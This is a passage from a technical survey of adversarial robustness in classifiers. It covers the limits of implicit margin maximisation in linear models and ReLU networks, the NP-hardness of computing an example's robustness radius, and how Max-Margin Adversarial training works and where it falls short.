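For separable data, Rosset and colleagues proved in 2004 that as the penalty weight λ goes to zero, the solution converges in direction to a classifier with the largest margin in the penalty's norm. Faghri and colleagues observe that the proof works for every norm. We penalise the ℓ1 norm to protect against ℓ∞ attacks, and the ℓ∞ norm to protect against ℓ1 attacks. Unlike min-max training, this does not require knowing ε*, and if the solution is unique, it no longer depends on the optimiser.

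An example shows why λ has to be so small. Suppose two classifiers have weights of the same norm c. The first has a score margin of c on all 10,000 training examples. The second has a margin of 0.9c on one example and much larger margins on the rest. Under the exponential loss, their total losses are about 10,000·exp(−c) and exp(−0.9c). The first classifier has the larger radius, but its loss is lower only when c is above about 92. At that point both losses are about 10⁻³⁶, close to the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent at full precision.

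The hinge loss avoids this difficulty because it becomes exactly zero once all score margins reach 1. A small positive λ then gives the exact solution. In the two-point example with the total hinge loss and an ℓ2 penalty, every λ between 0 and 10 gives the hard-margin weights, (0.16, 0.12).

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are not differentiable at their corners, so plain gradient descent handles them poorly. Faghri and colleagues instead used proximal gradient methods, which alternate a gradient step on the loss with an exact step on the penalty.

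### The synthetic experiment

Faghri and colleagues tested these predictions on random data. They drew inputs with 100 features from a standard normal distribution and labelled them with a random linear classifier, so the data were always separable. The ratio of features to training examples, d/n, ranged from 1 to 32, so the largest training set had 100 examples and the smallest had 3. They trained for 10,000 steps, tuned the step size and other settings for each method, and repeated everything with three random seeds. They used CVXPY's solution as the reference for the largest radius.

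For each attack, one optimiser and one penalty came out on top:

| Attack norm | Ordinary training that reached the largest radius | Penalty that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | gradient descent with line search | ℓ2 |
| ℓ∞ | coordinate descent | ℓ1 |
| ℓ1 | sign gradient descent | ℓ∞ |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | gradient descent on a two-layer convolutional network | ℓ1 norm of the Fourier coefficients |

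According to one sentence in the paper, coordinate descent reaches the largest ℓ2 radius. This must be a slip, because the method in the paper's corollary is gradient descent.

The gap between the right method and the wrong ones widened as d/n increased. A single random example with 100 features shows roughly how large the gap can become. Gradient descent from zero produces weights proportional to the example and an ℓ∞ radius of about 1.25, while coordinate descent uses only the largest feature and reaches a radius of about 2.7. With more examples, fewer classifiers fit all the labels, so the choice of optimiser matters less.

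Coordinate descent left a small gap to the CVXPY solution after 10,000 steps, because it approaches the minimum ℓ1 norm more slowly than gradient descent approaches the minimum ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 penalty also left a small gap, because numerical errors ruled out very small values of λ. The convolutional network converged slowly too, but the explicit Fourier penalty came close to the CVXPY solution. On problems this small, a convex solver is simpler and more exact than any of these methods. The experiment is mainly useful for checking that training approaches the limits in the theorems within a realistic number of steps.

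### What min-max training converges to

A similar theorem holds when the loss includes attacks. Tsilivis and colleagues analyse min-max training of a linear model with the exponential loss, in the limit of very small steps. The attack is bounded in one norm, and steepest descent uses another. If the budget ε is below ε*, the weights converge to a classifier that maximises the smallest worst-case score margin divided by the norm of the weights, measured in the optimiser's norm. Li and colleagues had earlier proved this for gradient descent.

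Write ‖w‖ₒ for the optimiser's norm and ‖w‖⁎ for the dual of the attack norm. Tsilivis and colleagues show that the limit also solves

$$\min_w\; \|w\|_o + \lambda\|w\|_* \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

for some λ that grows with the budget. The optimiser contributes one norm and the attack contributes the other. We can calculate λ exactly. Let m(w) be the smallest score margin without an attack, and let g be the largest value of the ratio that training maximises:

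1. An attack takes ε‖w‖⁎ off every score margin, so the ratio is (m(w) − ε‖w‖⁎)/‖w‖ₒ.
2. No classifier exceeds g. Every w therefore satisfies g‖w‖ₒ + ε‖w‖⁎ ≥ m(w), with equality at the limit of training.
3. Among all w with m(w) ≥ 1, the limit of training, suitably scaled, therefore has the smallest possible value of g‖w‖ₒ + ε‖w‖⁎.
4. Dividing by g gives λ = ε/g.

Without attacks, λ is zero, and only the optimiser's norm matters. As ε approaches ε*, g falls to zero and λ grows without limit, so only the attack's norm matters. Between these extremes, raising the budget never reduces the final training radius.

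If the optimiser matches the attack, the two norms are the same and the objective is (1 + λ)‖w‖⁎, so λ does not affect the solution. Gradient descent with ℓ2 attacks therefore reaches the largest ℓ2 radius, and coordinate descent with ℓ∞ attacks reaches the largest ℓ∞ radius. Both results hold for every budget ε below ε*, including zero, which is training without attacks.

Attacks can still change how fast training approaches its limit. In the two-point example that started at right angles to (4, 3), ordinary gradient descent never removed the initial weights. An ℓ2 attack shrinks them by adding a term to the gradient. Wang and colleagues prove that min-max training of a linear model can be as fast as ordinary training if only the number of steps is counted. For attacks in an ℓs norm with s above 1 and up to 2, the gap to the limit falls as log n / T, or as log n / T² with acceleration. Their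 rates for s above 2 do not include ℓ∞.

The budget does matter for the most common combination, gradient descent with ℓ∞ attacks. The table shows the limits for the two-point example, where ε* is 4:

| Budget ε | Direction of the final weights | λ | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 3) | 0 | 3.57 |
| 1 | (3, 2) | 0.28 | 3.60 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 0.89 | 3.67 |
| 2.5 | (3, 1) | 1.58 | 3.75 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 3 | 4 |
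| 3.5 | (1, 0) | 7 | 4 |

Here a budget of 3 is enough to reach the largest radius, although in general only budgets close to ε* are guaranteed to give a radius near the largest. The radius can also increase suddenly as the budget grows. In the example with 3,072 features, where ε* is 10, training without attacks gives an ℓ∞ radius of 1.03, and a budget of 0.9 raises it only to 1.26. A budget of 1 removes all the small features from the classifier, which raises the radius to 10.

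This dependence probably explains why Faghri and colleagues found that adversarial training needed the exact value of ε* to produce a maximally robust linear classifier. They tested with ℓ∞ attacks, and gradient descent, the usual training method, does not match the ℓ∞ norm. According to the theorem, any budget smaller than ε* would eventually have worked with coordinate descent.

Tsilivis and colleagues include a budget of exactly ε* in their theorem and point out that every classifier that withstands this budget has the same margin, zero. But their proof requires the loss to fall to zero, which is impossible at ε*. Training can then settle on a classifier with a smaller radius, as it did in the threshold example. The safe choice for min-max training is a budget slightly below ε*, and with a matching optimiser the budget can be far below ε*.

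## Neural networks: what no longer holds

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation of size ε reduces the margin of every training example by the same amount, ε‖w‖⁎. This let us remove first δ and then ε from the largest-radius problem.

Faghri and colleagues point out that the argument fails at its first step for a neural network. The damage a perturbation does now depends on both the input and the perturbation's size, so δ stays in the problem and every constraint contains its own optimisation. ε stays too. We can still rescale the scores, but no single number like ‖w‖⁎ gives the damage per unit of perturbation for every example, so we can't replace maximising ε with minimising a norm.

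### Networks that are linear near the data

Part of the argument survives if the score is exactly linear within some distance ξ of every training example. For such classifiers, Faghri and colleagues prove that the problem becomes

$$\max_{f,\;\varepsilon<\xi}\;\{\varepsilon \mid y_i f(x_i) > \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|_* \;\text{ for all } i\}$$

The gradient ∇ₓf(x), which lists how fast the score changes with each input number, replaces w. An example's radius is its score margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. Each example has its own gradient, so no rescaling turns maximizing the radius into a minimum-norm problem. Faghri and colleagues recover a maximum-margin problem only by assuming that the gradient has the same norm near all the data.

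Most of the theory concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. The networks' scores are piecewise linear, so almost every training example lies inside a linear region. But the formula gives the exact radius only if its result is smaller than ξ. If the result is larger, we know only that the radius is at least ξ.

Take a training example at 0 with label +1 and the score

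$$f(x) = 1 - 10\max(0,\, x-0.1)$$

The slope at 0 is zero, so the formula gives an infinite radius. The true radius is 0.2, because the score starts to fall at 0.1 and reaches zero at 0.2. The formula can also underestimate the radius. With f(x) = 0.5 + max(0, x − 0.5) and a positive example at 1, it gives a radius of 1, but no perturbation causes an error because the score never drops below 0.5.

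The overestimate is the more dangerous mistake. It is an example of gradient masking, where the gradient is almost zero near the data but the score changes sharply a little further away. This change appears as large curvature in a smooth network and as a jump in slope at a kink in a ReLU network.

Gradient masking also makes attacks such as PGD miss errors, because they follow the gradient. If we attack the example above with a budget of 0.3, PGD never moves when it starts from the unaltered input. When it starts from a random point between −0.3 and 0.3, it finds the error only if that point is above 0.1, so a single run fails two times out of three.

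Faghri and colleagues warn that training with strong penalties on the gradient or the curvature can lead to masking. A penalty on the gradient at the training points is lowest when the score is flat there, and training can achieve this by moving the steep part slightly further out. In the example, the penalty would be zero, but the radius would still be only 0.2. A large value of the formula is therefore weak evidence of robustness until a stronger attack or a certificate confirms it.

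### Computing one example's radius exactly is NP-hard

Computing the radius exactly would avoid these errors, but no efficient method can do this for every ReLU network unless P = NP. The proof encodes 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, as a question about one example's radius. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every condition in a list, with conditions such as "a or not b or c".

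1. Give the network one input number per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Place the example at 0.5 in every coordinate. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.5 can then reach every combination of zeros and ones.
2. For each condition, add a ReLU unit. For "a or not b or c", it computes max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.
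3. For each variable, add max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1). For a between 0 and 1, this is the distance from a to the nearer end, so it is zero only at 0 and 1.
4. Let the score be the sum of all these terms, and give the example the label +1.

The score is positive at the example and never negative within a distance of 0.5 from it. Within that distance, it is zero only where every variable is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. A zero score counts as an error, so the radius is 0.5 if the conditions have a solution and larger if they don't. Computing the radius is therefore enough to solve 3-SAT.

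The network in this construction has a single hidden layer, so restricting the depth does not help. The result does not mean that the calculation must take exponential time, or that trained networks are as hard as the worst case. But maximising the training radius requires the radius of every training example, and each weight update changes all of these radii.

### Training maximises a margin in parameter space

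Ordinary training found the largest radius of a linear model without any attacks. Similar theorems exist for networks, but the margin in them is a different quantity. They mostly cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters θ by c multiplies every score by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks of any depth are homogeneous if they have no biases and no skip connections. Two-layer ReLU networks can have biases in the hidden layer and are still homogeneous, with L = 2. The margin in question is

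$$\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i f(x_i;\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L}$$

Lyu and Li, followed by Ji and Telgarsky, analysed gradient descent with very small steps. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to steepest descent in any norm. Once the total exponential loss is below 1, which means that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of γ never decreases. Any direction the parameters settle into satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimising ‖θ‖ while keeping every score margin at 1 or more. Roughly, these conditions mean that no small change to the parameters reduces the norm, to first order, without breaking a constraint. An earlier version of the proof, published in 2025, gave the full result only for norms whose square is smooth, which excluded coordinate descent and sign gradient descent. The revised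 proof covers both.

Satisfying the KKT conditions is weaker than maximising γ. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) gives very simple settings in which gradient descent with tiny steps fails to maximise the margin even locally.

Later work covers more networks and optimisers. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves approximate KKT conditions for networks that are not exactly homogeneous. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same kind of margin problem for Adam and Muon. In experiments by Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues on a pair of handwritten digits, Adam with default settings at first raised the margin that sign gradient descent maximises. It moved towards the margin that gradient descent maximises only once the loss was below about 10⁻⁷, which a typical run wouldn't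 reach. This matches Adam's behaviour on linear models.

All of these results divide the score by the size of the parameters. In a linear model the parameters are w, whose norm also measures how fast the score changes with the input, so a large margin means a large radius. In a network, the size of the parameters may not reflect how fast the score changes with the input, so a large margin doesn't guarantee a large radius.

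*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows this with a small example. In 100 dimensions, the example has 100 training inputs, each with a 10 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Half are labeled positive and half negative. Two networks each have one hidden unit per training input, whose output is added to the score if that input's label is positive and subtracted if it is negative. In the network with biases, unit j computes max(0, 0.2xⱼ − 1), so it outputs zero unless xⱼ exceeds 5. In the network without biases, unit j computes max(0, 0.1xⱼ). Both networks classify every training example with a score margin of exactly 1.

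The table compares them. It uses the smallest parameter norm obtainable by shifting scale between the two layers, which doesn't affect the scores.

| | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Squared ℓ2 norm of the parameters | 204 | 20 |
| Normalised margin γ | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| ℓ2 radius from the gradient formula | 5 | 10 |
| True ℓ2 radius | 5 | 1.4 |

The network without biases has ten times the normalised margin of the network with biases, but less than a third of its radius. Without biases, each training input lies exactly at the kink of the 99 other units, so a small increase in all 50 coordinates of the opposite class activates 50 units at once. The gradient formula leaves out this effect entirely if we follow the usual convention that a ReLU has slope zero at its kink. The gap in radius grows with the dimension d, because the radius is √d/2 with biases and never exceeds √2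 without them.

A large γ does guarantee something. In a two-layer network with input weights wⱼ and output weights vⱼ, a perturbation δ changes the score by at most

$$\|\delta\|_2\sum_j |v_j|\,\|w_j\|_2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The ℓ2 radius of every training example is therefore at least 2γ. But this bound is 0.1 for the network without biases and 0.01 for the one with biases, so it is far too loose to rank the two networks correctly.

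### Training can miss a robust network that exists

The example does not show which of the two networks training would produce. Vardi and colleagues therefore analyse every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions for the ℓ2 norm. Their training inputs have length √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1.

A robust network exists under mild conditions. If the inner product of any two different inputs is at most cd in absolute value, for some c below 1, and there is at least one hidden unit per example, then some network classifies every training example correctly with a radius above (1 − c)√d/4. As in the network with biases, each unit responds to one example.

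The negative theorem needs stronger assumptions. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two training inputs, and let m be the number of examples. Each class must contain at least a fixed fraction of them, and

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

Under these conditions, for every KKT network, a single perturbation changes the prediction on every training example when it is added for one class and subtracted for the other. It is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, and its size is at most a constant times √(d/m). If the inputs are nearly orthogonal and m is proportional to d, a perturbation of constant size is enough, whereas the robust network withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d. This holds for any network width and any starting weights, provided that training reaches a loss below 1.

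The limit on m excludes most real datasets. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 numbers each, so m could be at most 1,024 even if the images were exactly orthogonal. The dataset has 50,000 images, and they are not orthogonal. Vardi and colleagues also prove a version that restricts only the examples with the smallest score margin. In simulations, they trained networks on random inputs with random labels, using up to d^1.5 examples, or about 32,000 for d = 1,000. At least 92% of the examples ended up within 10% of the smallest margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predictions for all of those. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units had almost no effect. However, training continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which is far lower than in normal practice.

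*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new data. The inputs come from k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and all points in a cluster share one label. The training set needs about k(ln d)² examples. With high probability, every KKT network classifies new points correctly, but a perturbation of size at most a constant times √(d/k) changes the predicted label of almost all of them. Some other two-layer network is just as accurate and has a robustness radius above √d/8 on almost all new points.

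If the clusters are very tight, their centres are orthogonal and the classes are balanced, the convex-hull formula gives a largest radius of √(d/k) for linear classifiers. So a trained ReLU network of any width has a radius at most a constant times that of a hard-margin SVM. A network could in principle have a radius about √k times larger, but ordinary training doesn't produce such a network.

Frei and colleagues note that when the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule does classify new points correctly, with a robustness radius proportional to √d. But it did poorly on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, so real images are not arranged in such tight clusters. This is a good reason to read the theorems as proof that the failure can happen, and not as a prediction of its size on image data.

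Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, fix the output layer, start from tiny weights and follow gradient descent for a finite number of steps. The finite number matters because convergence to a KKT point can be very slow. They show that the weights of each hidden unit instead approach the average of all the cluster centres in one class. The network is then sensitive to every cluster direction at once, as a linear classifier is, so its radius shrinks as k grows.

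The proof requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰ and the number of examples at least as fast as k⁷, where k is the number of clusters. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. The true requirements are probably much milder, because the units also learned averages in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and only 1,000 examples.

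### Changing the activation or the labels

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the clustered data and replace the ReLU. A hidden unit with weights w now outputs

$$\frac{\max(0,\, w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a higher p multiplies the ReLU's output by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w. With p = 3, a unit at 60 degrees to the input produces a quarter of the ReLU's output. A unit that points between several clusters therefore responds weakly to all of them, so training favours units that point at a single cluster.

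Min and Vidal compare two explicitly defined classifiers for K clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1. The first uses the average direction of each class and has an ℓ2 radius of about 1/√K, or 0.32 for ten clusters. The second uses the new activation, with p at least 2 and one direction per cluster, and has a radius of about 0.71 for any K. This is half the distance between two centres, so it reaches the closest-pair limit.

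Min and Vidal conjecture that training from small weights leads to the averaging classifier with ReLU units, and to the robust one when p is at least 3 but not too large. *Feature Averaging* proves the ReLU part of the conjecture for networks with a fixed output layer. For the new activation, they prove only a result about the early phase of training, on a dataset that consists of the cluster centres. With p = 1, units close to the average direction stay close to it, and with p of 3 or more, units that start away from it do not get closer. The rest of the evidence is a simulation with 1,000 dimensions, ten clusters and 2,000 hidden units, in which the trained networks matched both predictions.

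Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, so that each digit acts as a cluster. Robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack rose with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ReLU. But the hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the gain. Gradient masking may also have inflated robust accuracy, because a high p makes many gradients very small and the attack relies on gradients. They found a similar gain on ordinary digit recognition with several types of attack, which makes masking less likely but doesn't rule it out.

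The new activation keeps the network homogeneous with L = 2, so the theorems about γ still apply. The harm in the clustered examples therefore comes from combining a preference for small parameters with ReLU units, and the preference is not harmful in itself.

More detailed labels can have the same effect as a new activation. Li and colleagues prove that if we train the network to predict the cluster and then merge its predictions into the two classes, gradient descent reaches a radius proportional to √d. The proof uses the same demanding assumptions on dimension and sample size. The larger radius depends on gradient descent as well as the labels, since the paper also constructs a network that fits all the cluster labels but still has the small radius.

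This was tested with ResNet18, a standard image network, on odd versus even digits and on CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into two groups of five. Training on the ten original labels gave higher robust accuracy under ℓ2 PGD attacks than training on the two merged labels. If a dataset has subclass labels, they are worth keeping during training, because using them doesn't require generating attacks. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on all ten labels and are still easy to fool, so finer labels don't replace a proper defence.

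### What remains of robustness at no extra cost

For linear models, a small enough penalty gave the largest radius without adversarial training. Faghri and colleagues tested a similar idea by reducing the penalty in TRADES for a deep network on CIFAR-10, but this made robustness worse. They suspect that a larger network and longer training would reverse the result, but they didn't test this. Wei and colleagues extended the theorem on vanishing penalties to ReLU networks in 2019, but the extended theorem still concerns the size of the parameters, so it doesn't give the largest radius in input space.

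The linear guarantee still holds if we freeze a network and train only a linear classifier on top of its features. Gradient descent then finds the largest ℓ2 radius in feature space, under the same conditions as before. To turn this into a guarantee for inputs, we need a bound G on how far an input perturbation of size 1 can move the features. The input radius is at least the feature radius divided by G. This lower bound is useful only if G is small, and ordinary training does nothing to keep it small.

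The optimiser also affects robustness even when training includes attacks. In their earlier study of min-max training, Tsilivis and colleagues found evidence from experiments with deep image classifiers that the choice of optimiser matters more as the perturbation budget grows. But no theorem identifies the best optimiser for a network under a given attack norm, so we have to compare optimisers by measuring the robustness of the trained networks.

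The negative theorems apply only to training without attacks. In the clustered setting, min-max training with a budget somewhat below √d/8 has a solution that classifies almost every point correctly under attack, which the averaging network fails to do when k is large. The min-max objective therefore favors a robust network over the averaging network, but none of these theorems guarantees that gradient descent will find a robust one.

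## Neural networks: methods that enlarge the radius of each example

Ordinary training does not ensure that a neural network has large robustness radii. Ding and colleagues' Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training pursues them more directly, by estimating the radius of each training example as the network trains and changing the weights to increase it. Most later methods either borrow from MMA or try to correct it.

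### The objective of MMA training

MMA training treats examples differently depending on whether the network currently gets them right. Write r(x, y) for an example's robustness radius and J for an ordinary classification loss such as cross-entropy. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\max\{0,\; d_{\max}-r(x_i,y_i)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}J(x_j,y_j)$$

For a correctly classified example, the loss is the amount by which its radius falls short of a threshold, d_max, and is zero once the radius reaches d_max. A misclassified example has a radius of zero, and a small change to the weights usually leaves it at zero, so the radius provides no useful gradient. The objective therefore uses the ordinary loss for these examples until the network classifies them correctly. The constant β sets the balance between the two sums.

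### Differentiating the radius

Minimising this objective by gradient descent requires knowing how the radius changes with the weights. The radius is itself the solution of a minimisation problem over the perturbations that succeed, and that set changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, which supports the gradient step in min-max training, doesn't apply directly because it requires a fixed set of allowed perturbations.

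A short argument gives the answer. Write m for the score margin and δ* for the shortest perturbation that makes the network wrong:

1. The point x + δ* lies on the decision boundary, so its score margin is zero.
2. Suppose that a small change to the weights raises the score margin at this point by a. The network now gets the point right, and an attacker has to go further.
3. Moving outwards lowers the score margin by at most ‖∇ₓm‖⁎ per unit of distance. The boundary has therefore moved away by a divided by that slope.

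So the gradient of the radius is

$$\nabla_\theta\, r = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, m(x+\delta^*)}{\|\nabla_x\, m(x+\delta^*)\|_*}$$

For example, a one-dimensional classifier with the score θ − x² and θ = 4 has a positive example at 1. The nearest boundary point is 2, so the radius is 1. At the boundary point, the score's slope has magnitude 4 and raising θ by one unit raises the score by one unit, so the formula predicts that the radius grows by a quarter of any small increase in θ. Raising θ to 4.1 moves the boundary to about 2.025, as predicted.

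The numerator matters most in practice. Any loss that falls as the score margin rises has a gradient proportional to the numerator, so gradient descent on the loss at x + δ* increases the radius. MMA therefore closely resembles adversarial training, except that each example's perturbation size equals its current radius.

Ding and colleagues prove their version of the formula for scores and norms that are twice differentiable near δ*, which excludes ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ norm. Their printed formula omits a minus sign that their proof implies. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) derives the form above, which also covers ℓ∞ if the score is differentiable at the boundary point.

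For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues rely on a weaker argument. They fix a ball of the current radius around the example. The worst score margin in this ball is exactly zero. If an update raises the worst margin above zero, the network classifies every point in the ball correctly, so the new radius must be larger than the old one. Because the ball does not depend on the weights, a version of Danskin's theorem applies again.

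### A softer boundary

With more than two classes, the gradient of the score margin jumps whenever a different wrong class takes the lead, and Ding and colleagues found that this made training unstable. They replaced the highest wrong score with a smooth upper bound:

$$m_{\text{soft}}(x) = f_y(x) - \log\sum_{j\ne y}\exp f_j(x)$$

The soft margin is never larger than the true one, so the distance to the soft boundary is a lower bound on the robustness radius. For K classes, the soft margin is smaller by at most log(K − 1), or 2.2 for ten classes. For example, if the true class has a score of 2 and the nine others have scores of 0, the true margin is 2 but the soft margin is 2 − log 9, or about −0.2. The point is then on the wrong side of the soft boundary even though the prediction is right.

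Cross-entropy has the same gradient direction as the negative of the soft margin, so the final algorithm uses cross-entropy at the perturbed point. On the soft boundary, the true class has a probability of one half, so every perturbed example has a cross-entropy of log 2, or 0.69, whatever its radius. The loss on the perturbed images is therefore a poor guide to progress. Ding and colleagues instead monitored the average estimated radius on 5,000 held-out images and kept the network with the largest average.

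This shortcut drops the denominator of the gradient formula. Suppose two examples have the same radius, but the score margin has a slope of 1 at the first example's boundary point and 10 at the second's. Raising both margins by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the first radius but only 0.01 to the second. The true gradient therefore gives the first example ten times the weight of the second, whereas cross-entropy weights them equally. For this reason, Xu and colleagues object that MMA does not properly follow the gradient of the radius.

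### One training step

Finding δ* exactly is intractable, so MMA approximates it with PGD followed by bisection. On CIFAR-10, one step works as follows:

1. Classify a batch of images and separate the right predictions from the wrong ones.
2. For each correctly classified image, look up the radius estimated in the previous epoch, or pass over the data. Run ten steps of PGD with this radius as the budget.
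3. Keep only the direction of the resulting perturbation. Use ten rounds of bisection to find where the soft margin reaches zero along that direction. If PGD succeeded, search between the original image and the perturbed one. If it failed, search from the perturbed image outwards, up to 1.05 times d_max.
4. Store the length of the new perturbation as the image's estimated radius. If it is below d_max, add the perturbed image to the batch.
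5. Update the weights using the perturbed images and the unaltered ones.

Suppose an image has a stored radius of 6/255, d_max is 32/255, and PGD fails at 6/255. Bisection then searches between 6/255 and 33.6/255 and might find the boundary at 7.5/255. The next epoch starts from that value.

The search's estimate can be too high if PGD returns a direction in which the boundary is unusually far away, or too low because the soft boundary lies inside the true one. Bisection locates the crossing precisely along one line, but it can't correct a poor choice of line. Ding and colleagues point out that another minimum-size attack could replace the search.

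### Adding a loss on unaltered images

When Ding and colleagues trained with this objective alone, the loss became very flat around each image. PGD then has little gradient to follow and finds poor directions, so training uses inaccurate radii.

Their remedy was to add ordinary cross-entropy on all the unaltered images, with a weight of 1/3, and to give the MMA loss a weight of 2/3. This works out differently for each kind of example:

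| Example | Weight on the unaltered image | Weight on the perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | none |
| Right, radius below d_max | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Right, radius at least d_max | 1/3 | none |

Lowering the loss at the original image makes the loss rise more steeply towards the boundary, where it stays near 0.69. In plots of the loss between images and their perturbed copies, most curves were steeper after the change.

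With d_max at 32/255 and no extra loss, the network kept 53.7% accuracy at 8/255 under PGD attacks aimed directly at it. Adding perturbations crafted against other networks reduced its accuracy to 46.3%, so the direct attacks had missed successful perturbations for more than 7% of the images. The extra loss cut the gap between the two accuracies to 3 points.

It also lowered clean accuracy, from 86.1% to 84.4%, even though the term only rewards correct answers on clean images. Ding and colleagues explain that steeper slopes lead to stronger attacks during training, which puts more emphasis on robustness. They tried three pairs of weights on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, found that 1/3 and 2/3 worked best, and used them in all other experiments. The remaining gap of 3 points suggests that the search still overestimated some radii.

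### What a fixed budget does to an example's radius

The same reasoning shows how min-max training affects the radius of a single example. Suppose that an update succeeds in its own terms, so that the worst score margin within the budget ε rises from s to something higher. Ding and colleagues consider the shortest perturbation that brings the score margin down to the old value s, and prove that the update never shortens it. Its relation to the radius depends on the budget:

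- If ε equals the radius, s is zero. The shortest perturbation that reaches zero is the radius itself, so the update increases the radius directly.
- If ε is smaller than the radius, s is positive. A perturbation reaches s before it reaches zero, so the update raises a lower bound on the radius.
- If ε is larger than the radius, s is negative. A perturbation reaches zero before it reaches s, so the update raises only an upper bound.

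An upper bound on the radius can rise while the radius itself falls. Suppose a positive example's score falls linearly with distance, from 1 at the example to −1 at a distance of 2. The score reaches 0 at a distance of 1, so the radius is 1, and the worst score within a budget of 2 is −1. Now suppose an update makes the score reach 0 at a distance of 0.8 and then level off at −0.5. The worst score within the budget improves from −1 to −0.5, but the radius shrinks from 1 to 0.8.

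The radius can shrink with a small budget too. With a budget of 0.5, the worst score in the example is 0.5. An update could raise it to 0.6 but make the score fall steeply beyond the budget, reaching zero at a distance of 0.8. Still, the radius cannot fall below a small budget as long as the updates keep improving the worst score, whereas a budget above the radius provides no such floor.

The theorem uses the plain score margin as the loss. With cross-entropy, the lower-bound result holds approximately when the budget is no larger than the distance to the soft boundary. Ding and colleagues conclude that min-max training with a large budget should start with a small one. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 24/255, ordinary min-max training failed, with 10.9% clean accuracy. When they raised the budget steadily from zero over the first 50 epochs, the network reached 58.4% clean accuracy, and 41.1%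 under attack at 8/255. This fits the theorem, but other explanations are possible, since a gradual start makes many difficult optimisation problems easier.

Ding and colleagues tested the prediction more directly by tracking the ℓ2 radii of 500 random CIFAR-10 training images. After every epoch, they estimated the radii with a 1,000-step attack that looks for small perturbations. They compared a network trained by MMA with d_max at 3.0 with one trained by min-max training with a budget of 2.5. Most radii started near zero, and both methods increased the average. But under min-max training, some radii stayed close to zero throughout, while others grew beyond 2.5. By the end, 37.8% of the images had a radius below 0.05 after min-max training, compared with 20.4% after MMA.

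The gap is far too large to come from the choice of 500 images, but it was measured on only one pair of networks. The min-max budget was extreme, at five times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses on CIFAR-10. A smaller budget would exceed the radius of fewer images and probably leave fewer of them near zero. Even MMA left a fifth of its training images with a radius near zero. Some of these were probably misclassified and so had a radius of exactly zero, which means the training radius of the whole network was zero or close to it.

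### How MMA departs from the strict problem

The strict problem requires every training point to be classified correctly and maximises the smallest radius. MMA allows errors but penalises them, and it adds up the radii of the correct examples, each capped at d_max. If d_max is no larger than the largest training radius ε*, the total loss can reach zero, but only if the classifier gets every example right with a radius of at least d_max. The ideal solution when d_max equals ε* is therefore a maximally robust classifier. If d_max is larger than ε*, minimising the loss requires trading some radii against others.

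The earlier threshold example, with one negative at 0 and nine positives at 1, shows the change. Its largest training radius is 0.5. The table gives the exact minimisers of the MMA objective with β = 1 and the logistic loss for errors:

| d_max | Best threshold | Training radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | at least 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, because the negative counts as wrong |

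When d_max is above 0.5, the nine positives outweigh the single negative and push the threshold towards it. At d_max = 1, misclassifying the negative gives a loss of 0.69, while any threshold that classifies all ten points correctly gives a loss above 1. The radius shrinks gradually, though. With d_max at 0.6, MMA keeps a radius of 0.4, whereas min-max training with a fixed budget of 0.6 may misclassify the negative.

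Ding and colleagues deliberately set d_max high, up to 32/255 on CIFAR-10. The closest pair of differently labelled training images limits ε* to 27/255, so no classifier could reach zero loss at 32/255. At high thresholds, MMA mostly maximises an average, so the objections to averages as a measure of robustness apply to it.

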